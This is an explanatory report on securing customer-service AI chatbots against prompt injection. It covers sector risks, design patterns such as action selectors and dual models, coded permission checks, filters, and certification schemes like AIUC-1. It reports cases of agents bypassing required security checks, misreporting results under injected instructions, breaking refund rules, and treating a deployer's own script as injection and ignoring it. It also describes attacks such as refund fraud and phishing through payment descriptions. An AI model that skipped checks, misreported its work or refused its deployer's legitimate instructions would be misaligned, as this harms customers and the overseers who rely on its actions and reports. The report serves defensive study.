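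The physicians' review protects patients, but it also limits what the state can learn from the first phase, because the physicians may be the reason no patient comes to harm. It would be more useful to know how often they overruled the AI, and in which direction. By July, Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, thought the system was too cautious because it often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. The state had also taken several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, off the list over safety concerns. A system can be too cautious in easy cases and still be unsuitable for certain drugs.

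Critics object to AI prescription renewals in principle, as well as to their security. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the work as "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals". The American Medical Association replies that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", and Public Citizen argues that software should not refill prescriptions on its own. The Next Web's article accepts that there is a case for AI renewals but argues that the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, should set the rules instead of a state commerce department.

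HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers only some health chatbots. A clinic must have a contract with any vendor that handles patient records on its behalf, and the vendor must protect those records. The law generally does not cover a company that only offers health information to the public. A person who described the same symptoms to her clinic's chatbot and to a free one could have quite different legal protection if someone stole the conversations.

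### Energy: can the chat window reach the grid?

Energy companies use chatbots to answer questions about bills, take meter readings, arrange payment plans and record reports of power cuts. Operators normally keep operational technology, the computers that control power stations, pipelines and grids, on separate networks, so someone who compromised the chatbot would find it much easier to reach billing records than turbine controls.

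An attack on office systems can interrupt a physical service even when those systems are separate from the controls. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and fuel stopped flowing for several days. The attack did not involve a chatbot.

Cyber agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. They advise operators to consider whether AI suits the task and to keep people responsible for its decisions. They say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network over designs that give an outside AI system standing access to that network.

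The agencies wrote mainly about AI that helps run equipment, but the last recommendation also suits a customer chatbot. If the control network sends the chatbot a list of repair times, the chatbot can tell a customer when her power will be back, and it needs no way to send anything to the control network.

Some customer services affect physical equipment. Many energy suppliers can disconnect a home remotely through its smart meter, for example when a customer moves out. Others offer cheaper electricity to customers who let the supplier decide when their cars charge. If a chatbot could trigger either action, an attacker who controlled it could cut off a household or switch its car charger on and off.

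An attacker would need a very large number of households to threaten the grid that way. Grid operators in continental Europe hold reserves to cover the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. A home car charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so an attacker would have to switch roughly 430,000 chargers that are in use, all at once, to cause a change of that size. A manipulated conversation about one customer's charger could not do this, but a stolen token that covered every customer of a large supplier might come closer. Far fewer chargers could overload the cables in one neighbourhood.

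The rules reflect the same division between office and grid systems. The mandatory US security standards for the high-voltage grid, known as NERC CIP, cover systems that could affect its operation, so they normally exclude a customer website. The EU's NIS2 directive is broader, requiring most large and medium-sized companies in energy, telecoms and several other sectors to manage cyber risks from their suppliers and to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

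### Telecoms: the phone number as a key

A phone company's customer service is closer to its operations. Customers who have bought or lost a phone often ask to move their number to a new SIM card, the chip or built-in software that connects a phone to the network. Once the company makes the change, the new phone receives the customer's calls and texts.

A thief who tricked a telecoms chatbot into making that change would receive the security codes that the customer's bank sends by text. The bank would then mistake the thief for the customer, even if it had done everything right, including sending a code to the old number before accepting a new one.

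Thieves have long carried out such SIM swaps by deceiving or bribing human staff. Doing it through a chatbot is hypothetical, though Meta's password resets are a close parallel. In 2023, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules requiring mobile companies to authenticate customers securely before moving a number to a new SIM or another company. The requirement makes sense for chatbots as well as call centres, and a bank can reduce its own exposure by not relying on text messages for its most sensitive checks.

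### Government: wrong answers and redirected payments

Public bodies mostly use chatbots to explain rules about permits, taxes and benefits. In the best-known failure, New York City's chatbot gave false answers without being attacked. An attacker who could change a government chatbot's answers might do more harm, for example by giving the wrong deadline for a benefit claim or the wrong advice during a flood. People can't choose a different government, and they have good reason to treat an official website as authoritative.

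A government chatbot that can change records poses a risk much like that of a bank's chatbot. If it could change the account that receives someone's state pension, a thief could redirect the payments, and the pensioner might notice only when the money failed to arrive. The government could usually correct the record and pay again, but someone living on that pension might not be able to wait.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk, and imposes additional duties, if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the eligibility rules would normally not be high-risk, but the authority must still make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

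In the United States, government contracts may impose requirements before any general law does. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes a proposed clause for federal AI contracts that would make contractors keep all relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. This would help only if the right logs existed, which they often did not for the chatbot plugins described earlier.

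### The six agencies' advice on AI agents

Some official advice applies to all these sectors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and other companies. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced it on May 1, 2026, as joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

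The agencies use "agentic AI" to mean systems that combine a model with tools, data and some ability to plan and act without constant human intervention. The definition excludes a chatbot that only answers questions but seems to include a support assistant with tools, since one of the agencies' examples handles customer support tickets. The agencies divide the risks into five categories, which the bank's chatbot can illustrate.

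| Risk category | What the agencies mean | An example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | The chatbot's token reaches every account |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions only once | The software checks the customer's login when the chat starts, but not before it changes her number |
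| Behaviour | The agent does something unexpected, or an attacker manipulates it | The chatbot believes a false claim that staff have checked a passport |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | A second agent issues a refund because the chatbot wrongly reported that one was due |
| Accountability | Nobody can easily tell why the agent acted | The bank has a record of the change, but the vendor has the conversation |

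The categories overlap. In the agencies' customer support example, an organisation adds another company's scheduling component to its support agent without properly reviewing what the component can do. An attacker compromises the component and can use it to reach sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on permissions that the system approved earlier. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

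The agencies invented this case as an illustration, so it is not evidence that such attacks happen. It is plausible because the first step resembles the Drift breach, in which thieves also entered through a supplier. A bank could use the case as a test by withdrawing a customer's permission halfway through a trial conversation and checking whether the agent can still change her account.

The agencies' central advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". TechInformed gave a less strict version, reporting it as advice to start with such tasks before giving agents more autonomy. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar account to TechInformed's.

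Both readings have support. The agencies also recommend introducing agents in phases, with gradually increasing access, and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. That advice would have little purpose if agents did only low-risk work, so the agencies apparently expect some organisations to go further. On the strict reading, though, neither Utah's prescription service nor a bank that lets customers change their phone numbers by chat should use an agent.

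The agencies conclude that, until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Reversibility is a useful way to compare the sectors. A bank that notices a changed phone number in time can restore the old one in seconds, and it may be able to recall a payment. Binance was able to freeze or intercept less than half of what the thieves took. Nobody can make a stolen medical history secret again.

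Mayer Brown notes that the guidance, which contains more than 100 recommendations, is not legally binding but may influence what regulators come to expect. Crowell & Moring think it could also shape US government purchasing. The Defense Department plans mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, and Congress has told it to base them on existing cybersecurity documents as far as possible. Future contracts for military chatbots may therefore include some of the six agencies' recommendations.

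## Which designs limit what a manipulated chatbot can do?

Since nobody can rule out prompt injection, a deployer has to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a manipulated chatbot can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumption. Its rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that enforce this rule to some degree, but each makes the agent less useful than a general-purpose one.

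### Six design patterns

The simplest design is the action selector. The model matches a customer's request to an action on a fixed list, such as fetching a link to her last order or sending her to the password-change page. Software carries out the action and shows her the result. The model never receives that result, so instructions hidden in an order record can't reach it. The customer's own message does reach it, but at most she can make it pick the wrong action from a list of safe ones. The chatbot loses much of its ability to hold a conversation because it can't discuss what it has just looked up. Developers also have to foresee every request.

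A plan-then-execute agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step, though it can still change what the email says. The design doesn't protect against instructions in the user's own request, which are a serious danger for a public chatbot. It also works badly when a later step depends on what an earlier one finds.

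In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model, without dangerous tools, reads each document and returns something too simple to contain an instruction, such as "yes" or "no". Software then combines the answers. A shop could have each copy read one customer review and tick boxes such as "good price" or "easy to use". A malicious review could still make its own product look better, as any fake review can, but it couldn't change what the chatbot says about a rival product. The chatbot can't use anything in a review that the boxes don't cover.

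Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, ordinary software stores the address under a label. The planning model can then send a reply to that label without receiving the address. Hidden text can't redirect the planning model, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so something still has to check where the reply is going.

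In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program that sets out which tools will run and where each piece of data will go. CaMeL, a system of this kind from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, also tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test set described earlier, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. No injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded, but the system needed almost three times as much model input and output, which makes it more expensive to run.

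Context minimisation is meant to prevent manipulation through the customer's own message. The model turns the message into a database query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query's result alone. If a customer asks for the price of a car and adds instructions to give her a huge discount, those instructions are gone before the model writes the quote. Anything else she mentioned is also lost unless it was included in the query.

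### The furniture shop's chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply two of these patterns to a customer-service chatbot for a furniture retailer. The chatbot answers questions about opening hours, prices and assembly, and can also file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. They assume its documents come from inside the company and include no product reviews, so they consider hidden instructions in them unlikely and focus on what customers type.

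A customer might try to use a furniture shop's chatbot to return somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this by asking for the customer's credentials when an action begins, or by blocking access to any other customer's data during the session. An attacker might also trick an honest customer into pasting in a malicious prompt that makes the chatbot look up the customer's data and leak it through a web link. Someone might also get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and post a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the biggest problem is keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture.

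They consider three designs:

- A separate classifier decides whether each message is about furniture. It turns away few honest customers, but an attacker can combine a question about sofas with an unrelated request and get both through.
- An action selector compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs one only if the match is close enough. An attacker may be able to fool the matching, but all he gets is an approved request. An honest customer with an unusual question gets nothing.
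- Context minimisation lets the model summarise a result after the software has deleted the customer's message. A malicious prompt that she pasted in can no longer tell the model to put her data in a link.

The case study presents an argument about designs but doesn't test a working chatbot. Its priorities look dated after Meta's password resets, because the paper has only a couple of sentences on asking for credentials, and several real support assistants have failed at identity checks. The assumption about reviews is also optimistic, since most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied copied reviews. A shop using one of those plugins would have to exclude the reviews or process them separately.

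### One refund request, two chatbots

Suppose a thief has the order number and email address from a stranger's purchase of a $400 armchair. He tells the shop's chatbot that the chair arrived broken and that a manager has approved a full refund, then asks for the money to go to his new card.

In the first version of the chatbot, the model uses a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account's token lets the model read every order and refund any amount to any card. The system prompt tells the model to verify customers and follow the refund policy.

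In the second version, customers have to log in, and the shop's server keeps track of who they are. The model can only propose a refund, by naming an order and a reason, and ordinary code determines whether to pay it.

| | Broad service account | Model can only propose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The thief gives the stranger's email address, and the model accepts it | The thief has to log in, so the request is tied to his own account |
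| Order | The token opens any order, so the model finds the armchair | The code searches the thief's own orders and does not find the armchair |
| Approval | The model believes the story about the manager | The code would need a record of the approval, and there is none |
| Amount and card | The model enters $400 and the thief's card number | The code would take both from the original payment |
| Outcome | The payment system sees a valid token and pays the thief | The code rejects the proposal and logs it |

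A good model might refuse the thief in the first version too, but the shop would be relying on it to refuse every time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested a similar request, in which a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account he had not paid with. The system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule. When code compared the payment methods before the refund tool could run, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

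Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month-long test of two AI assistants that a company's staff were using. The assistants acted through service accounts with excessive permissions instead of with the permissions of the employee making the request.

The second version doesn't stop every fraud. A thief with the stranger's password would pass the ownership check, although the refund would go back to the stranger's card. A customer who falsely claims that her own chair is broken would also get a refund, because the code can't check the chair's condition. Shops already have this problem with human staff, and they can ask for the chair back before refunding the customer.

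The model could also tell a customer that her refund is on its way when it isn't. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a similar test, where the user asks an agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue one. The shop can avoid false confirmations by having software write all refund confirmations from the payment record.

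Coded checks need not make a chatbot much slower or less helpful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) added them to simulated airline and retail support agents. When the checks blocked an action, the agents followed policy better and still completed their tasks about as often. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond. Most of the effort probably goes into writing the rules and handling honest customers whose cases don't fit them.

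### Identity, permissions and timing

Some support agents still rely on the model to verify a customer's identity. In an example from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent accepted a matching email address and billing address as sufficient proof, though a thief could find out both. The customer record also contained an internal risk rating and staff notes about past refunds, which the agent had to keep out of its reply. If a separate login service had verified the customer, the shop could have given the model only the order details it needed.

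The shop should issue a token that covers only the logged-in customer and expires soon after the conversation ends, so that a thief who stole it could do little with it and only for a short time. Even a short-lived token can remain valid after the customer's permission has ended, for example if she logs out or an employee cancels the refund during the chat. The code therefore has to check the permission again immediately before it pays the refund.

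The system also has to refuse an action if a required check is unavailable. For example, a shop should hold refunds while its fraud check is down. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, made security services fail while agents were working with files and databases. In 41 of 249 completed runs, the agent found a way to finish without the required protection, although nobody had told it to skip the check. In a later experiment, agents committed 97 violations in 288 runs without enforcement and none in 576 runs in which software enforced the requirements at the moment of action.

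Minor tools need checks too. Many chatbots offer to email customers a transcript of the conversation. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that security researchers found a way to use this feature to send phishing emails from a company's own address. A shop could send transcripts only to the address on the customer's account and have software copy the text exactly.

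### Keeping strangers' text apart

Restricting tools does not help if the harm is in the chatbot's answer. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested an assistant at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They showed that an attacker could send a customer €0.02 with malicious instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could show her a convincing phishing message. The account comes from Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, but the weakness is easy to understand: the bank's own records contained text written by a stranger.

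The bank could keep payment descriptions out of the model's input and have the app display them directly. If the chatbot has to summarise them, a quarantined model could sort each payment into one of a fixed set of categories, such as rent or food. The chatbot would lose some detail but could still answer most questions about spending.

For website chatbots, Kaya and colleagues built a prototype that separates visitors' comments from the site's own text before the chatbot copies the page. Marking outside text as untrusted also makes attacks harder, according to David C, but the model still has to process that text.

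### Who confirms, and who can check afterwards

A customer's confirmation is useful only if she knows exactly what she is approving. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) divides a flight cancellation into two steps. The customer first gives her reason, which authorises nothing, and then confirms the exact action. The airline's software should write the confirmation message from the request it is about to carry out, because a manipulated model could describe a different action.

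Asking the customer to confirm an action protects them from instructions hidden in something the chatbot has read, but it is useless when the customer is the attacker, because a thief would confirm the refund. For large or unusual refunds, one of the shop's own employees needs to see the original records and decide. In another of the Era by Eon tests, a customer's comment on a support ticket falsely claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. If the chatbot repeated that claim in its summary, a busy employee might approve the payment without checking the records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, so sending them every refund could weaken the check.

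Good logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. For the refund chatbot, that would include the system prompt and every retrieved passage. He also points out that attackers usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls can give an early warning. In the second version of the refund chatbot, a customer who keeps naming other people's orders would stand out. The logs would contain personal data, so the shop would have to protect them.

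### How far do stricter prompts and training help?

The designs so far limit the damage from a successful attack. Stricter system prompts, training and filters try to make successful attacks rarer.

Changing the system prompt is the easiest defense. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested models that reported the results of a separate program for solving logic problems. Hidden instructions made them misreport the result in 61% of cases. A prompt that told the models to distrust outside notes cut this to 14%, but an attack written to defeat the new prompt raised it to 43%.

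Kaya and colleagues' stricter system prompts made no difference, on average, to the tool attack described earlier. Ordinary chat messages succeeded in 37% or 38% of trials with each of the three prompts. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar advice from Amazon's cloud business and the security training organisation SANS. Both regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions and recommend "default-deny", where software blocks every action unless a rule explicitly allows it.

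Training has produced much larger improvements. SecurityWeek reported that in one email test, an automated attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. More recently, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a web-browsing test, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

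Attackers can keep trying, though. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The actual figures were lower, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Attackers can usually make many attempts on a public chatbot by opening a new conversation after each failure.

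The newest models resist attacks far better, but Kurakin and colleagues successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon and concluded that developers should not rely on training alone. Google DeepMind (2025) gave similar advice a year earlier, saying that no model was completely immune.

A model that guards against manipulation can also reject legitimate instructions. In a transcript from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent treated its deployer's script for persuading customers to stay as apparent prompt injection and ignored it. The agent still escalated an $899 refund because it exceeded its $500 limit. A deployer can't rely on a model that picks which company instructions to follow, even if many customers would approve of it ignoring that script. The payment software should enforce the refund limit whether or not the model follows it.

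### Filters as one layer

An input filter checks messages and documents before the model processes them, and an output filter checks the model's replies or tool requests. Filters can stop familiar attacks at little expense and warn staff that someone is probing the chatbot. In Gemini, Google combines filters with adversarial training, the removal of suspicious links and requests for user confirmation.

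Measurements support using filters as an extra layer. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated software through a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents. Even attackers who knew how it worked succeeded only 4.76% of the time on short documents, though they succeeded 23.20% of the time on long ones.

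Filters are unreliable against attackers who adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences, including filters and training, on a small model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. In an earlier study, researchers broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

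Real chatbots have had the same problem. In December 2025, the security company Pen Test Partners disclosed that it had bypassed the guardrails on Eurostar's customer chatbot, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. The chatbot also failed to verify conversation identifiers, a flaw that a better filter would not have fixed.

Filters are more dependable when they apply an exact rule. A shop can remove every link that leads outside its own website without guessing why the model wrote it. No such rule would catch the thief's message about the armchair, because nothing in it shows that the order isn't his.

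Checks outside the model have faced fewer adaptive attacks than filters have, so their good results deserve some caution. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* tested Progent, which compares every tool call with a set of rules. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used a small model and only one handwritten adaptive attack. A fixed rule should be harder to defeat than a filter, because rewording a request doesn't change who owns an order. But the person writing the rule can leave something out. If a shop forgets to restrict which card receives a refund, the check will always approve a refund to a thief's card.

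## What testing, certification and insurance exist for deployed chatbots?

A deployer with good checks around its chatbot still needs evidence that they work, including evidence about software it can't inspect. A bank choosing a chatbot vendor might receive a safety report on the model, a summary of a penetration test and several certificates. Each covers a different part of the system, and the company being examined usually pays for the assessment.

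| Form of assurance | What it examines | Who does the work | How often | Who usually pays | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety report | The model, in the provider's own tests | The provider, sometimes with outside testers | At major releases | Model provider | A public document |
| Penetration test or red teaming | The running application, within an agreed scope | A security company or an in-house team | Often yearly and before big changes | Vendor or deployer | Full findings if it paid, otherwise a summary |
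| Bug bounty | Whatever researchers choose within the rules | Outside researchers | Continuously | The company running the programme | Usually no report |
| SOC 2 | A company's security controls | An accounting firm | Usually yearly | The company examined | A confidential report |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security | A certification body | Yearly checks in a three-year cycle | The company examined | A certificate |
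| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | A certification body | Yearly checks in a three-year cycle | The company examined | A certificate |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The security of an AI system, from design to retirement | The company itself or an assessor it hires | No fixed audit cycle | The company examined | Whatever evidence the company shares |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | The standard's publisher and an outside auditor | Quarterly tests and a yearly audit | The company examined | A certificate, and the audit report if the vendor shares it |

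### Evidence about the model

Model providers publish safety reports, or system cards, when they release major models. A report might show how often a model helped with dangerous requests and how often prompt injections succeeded. These figures help a bank compare models, but the provider chooses most of the tests and runs them with its own prompts and tools, not the bank's. A vendor can also switch models, so the bank needs to check that the report covers the version it is using.

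### Attacking the application

Security companies tend to use "penetration test" for an attack on the software and "red teaming" for an attempt to manipulate the model, though the terms overlap. A chatbot needs both. A penetration tester might change a conversation identifier to see if another customer's chat appears, a kind of check Eurostar's chatbot lacked. A red teamer might tell the chatbot that a manager has approved a refund.

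Before a security test, the client and the testers agree on what the testers may attack. If a bank commissions a test of its website but the chat window sends messages to the chatbot vendor's server, the testers need the vendor's permission to test that server. A test that uses a trial account and mock tools can miss excessive permissions on the live chatbot's access token. The testers normally rank the flaws they find by severity and suggest fixes. When a vendor pays for the test, its customers often see only a summary.

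Most companies decide for themselves how often to test. In the EU, DORA requires the most significant financial firms to undergo "threat-led" penetration tests at least every three years. In these tests, testers imitate real attackers and target live systems. They might test a chatbot if it supports one of the critical functions covered.

Bug bounty programmes, such as Intigriti's, suit chatbots because people with different ideas can keep looking for flaws long after an official test has ended. But the company that pays the bounties sets the rules, and some programmes don't pay for tricks that only make a chatbot say something false. A bank also learns little if its vendor has received few reports, because the product could be secure or the rewards could be low.

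### Certificates for the company

SOC 2 is the security audit that American business customers most often request. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets its criteria. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the vendor's controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses how well they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. A buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement can normally read what the auditor tested and which tests found problems.

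ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside certification body checks that a company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate states which part of the company it covers. A buyer can ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company uses and those it leaves out.

These audits are the most useful common certificates for judging the risk of a breach like Drift's, because they cover how a vendor protects its source code and stored credentials. Neither audit normally tests whether a customer can persuade a model to pay a refund.

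ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, takes a similar approach to AI. Auditors check whether a company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assessed their effects on people and planned for problems. The security executive Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system rather than the agent's behaviour. A well-managed company can therefore be certified even if one of its chatbots has a serious flaw.

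### The European baseline

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in January 2026 as a baseline for AI security. It is based on a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. They require companies to keep track of the system's components, protect its data and prompts, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

The standard EN 304 223 gives separate duties to developers and to the organisations that operate AI systems, so a bank must test a vendor's chatbot itself before deploying it, with the developer's help. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them. It doesn't set up a certification scheme, so a vendor that claims to meet it may have assessed itself.

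### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, including customer-service chatbots that use tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to combine a standard, audits and liability insurance, and to charge less to insure safer agents.

AIUC attached the full text of the July 15, 2026 release of its AIUC-1 standard to its *Response to Consultation*, which it filed with the Financial Stability Board a week after the release. The July release has 51 requirements, two more than the January version in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. The new requirements deal with leaked credentials and insecure code written by agents. AIUC updates the standard quarterly, so a later release may already apply to new certificates.

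| Domain | Requirements | Example for a bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's records out of another's conversation |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attempt prompt injection every quarter |
| Safety | 12 | Block answers on subjects outside banking |
| Reliability | 4 | Check each tool request before it runs |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a change of model |
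| Society | 2 | Document safeguards against use in cyberattacks |

Each requirement comes with controls, the specific measures a company can take to meet it. Limebear counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half optional, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Some apply only to agents with certain abilities, such as speaking or writing code.

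AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, much like the furniture shop's chatbot. The company must provide the limits on the agent's transactions, records of its tool calls and the settings that restrict which tools it can use. At least every three months, an outside tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data.

Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a company can earn the certificate without it. A company can also earn it without flagging risky replies for human review, letting people intervene in real time, or documenting which security duties belong to the platform vendor and which to the deployer.

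AIUC-1 does not specifically require a chatbot to verify a customer's identity before changing an account, which is the check that failed at Meta. Its general requirements on unauthorised actions could cover this, but only if a tester tried a request like the one the Instagram thieves made. A bank could ask its vendor to include that test.

### Tests, audit and certificate

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. The company and its assessors first decide which agents to cover. AIUC then reviews the company's policies and safeguards for gaps, helps the company close them, and runs its own technical tests. Finally, the outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard.

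According to AIUC's filing, AIUC reviews the assessment materials and then decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor decides, but the filing is the better authority on AIUC's own procedure.

For the technical tests, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks and difficult conversations, modelled on real AI failures, against the product that customers use. These include attempts to inject instructions, extract private data, trigger unsafe tool calls and draw out false or harmful answers. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. In its announcement, the company says the tests confirmed the agents' "robustness" but gives no pass rate.

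These totals can make the testing look more varied than it is. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that a large set of scenarios can contain many versions of one attack, such as translations. Mindgard sells a competing form of testing, but its point is fair. For a bank, a few dozen attempts to misuse the tool that changes customers' phone numbers might be more informative than thousands of general attacks.

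The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Mindgard found no published procedure for agents that fail a retest, and no list price for certification. Because the certificate reflects the annual audit, Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

### Two certified customer-service products

Intercom, a customer-service software company, has certified its AI agent, Fin, and says the quarterly testing covers "more than a thousand" risk scenarios. ElevenLabs' total is far higher, but the companies may be counting different things, since a tester can run one scenario in several ways. Intercom also holds SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so a bank considering Fin can get evidence about the company as well as the agent.

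Intercom tells customers that the certification validates its AI systems as "safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready". AIUC, however, says in its filing that neither assurance nor certification should imply "a guarantee of safety".

ElevenLabs sells a platform on which other companies build voice agents for customer support and sales. Its certificate does not automatically cover every agent a customer builds. Limebear says customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met and can then seek their own certificate, which typically takes four weeks. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, did this for a voice agent that answers enquiries. Its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests.

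That speed helps if the platform already has good safeguards. But an agent that discusses flats for sale has much less power than one that can change a bank customer's phone number. A bank building on the same platform would have to spend more time on the tools and permissions it adds.

Both companies also give technical advice on AIUC-1. Their experience is useful, especially on voice agents, where ElevenLabs helped shape the requirements. Their advisory role also means that companies seeking the certificate have some influence over its requirements.

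### Criticisms and AIUC's reply

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what to certify. A vendor could certify a simple version of its chatbot and sell the bank one with more tools. The requirements and controls in the July release still do not define the term, although AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board for the board's glossary.

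AIUC agrees that scope matters. It says in its filing to the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a financial firm has set up and controlled a particular AI system properly. It recommends that the record of each assessment include the model version, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and permissions, and it lists changes that should trigger a new review, such as a different model or a higher transaction limit. Because these are recommendations, a buyer can't assume that every AIUC-1 report contains this detail, but the list would still make a good set of questions for a vendor.

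Another complaint, from Zeltser, is that companies can meet some requirements in the safety and society domains with documents alone. The July text only partly supports him on safety, where three of the 12 requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. It supports him more on society, where the main evidence is the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AIUC-1 therefore relies on the safety reports described above for those two requirements.

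Several other requirements call mainly for paperwork, including a list of where the company processes data and plans for responding to failures. Paperwork can provide information that testing doesn't. For example, a bank needs to know who will phone its customers after a breach, and a simulated attack on the chatbot won't show that. Buyers can judge the certificate more easily if they know which requirements the assessors tested and which they checked on paper.

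AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. The most serious criticism, made by the security researcher Zack Korman, is that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to companies paying credit rating agencies to rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

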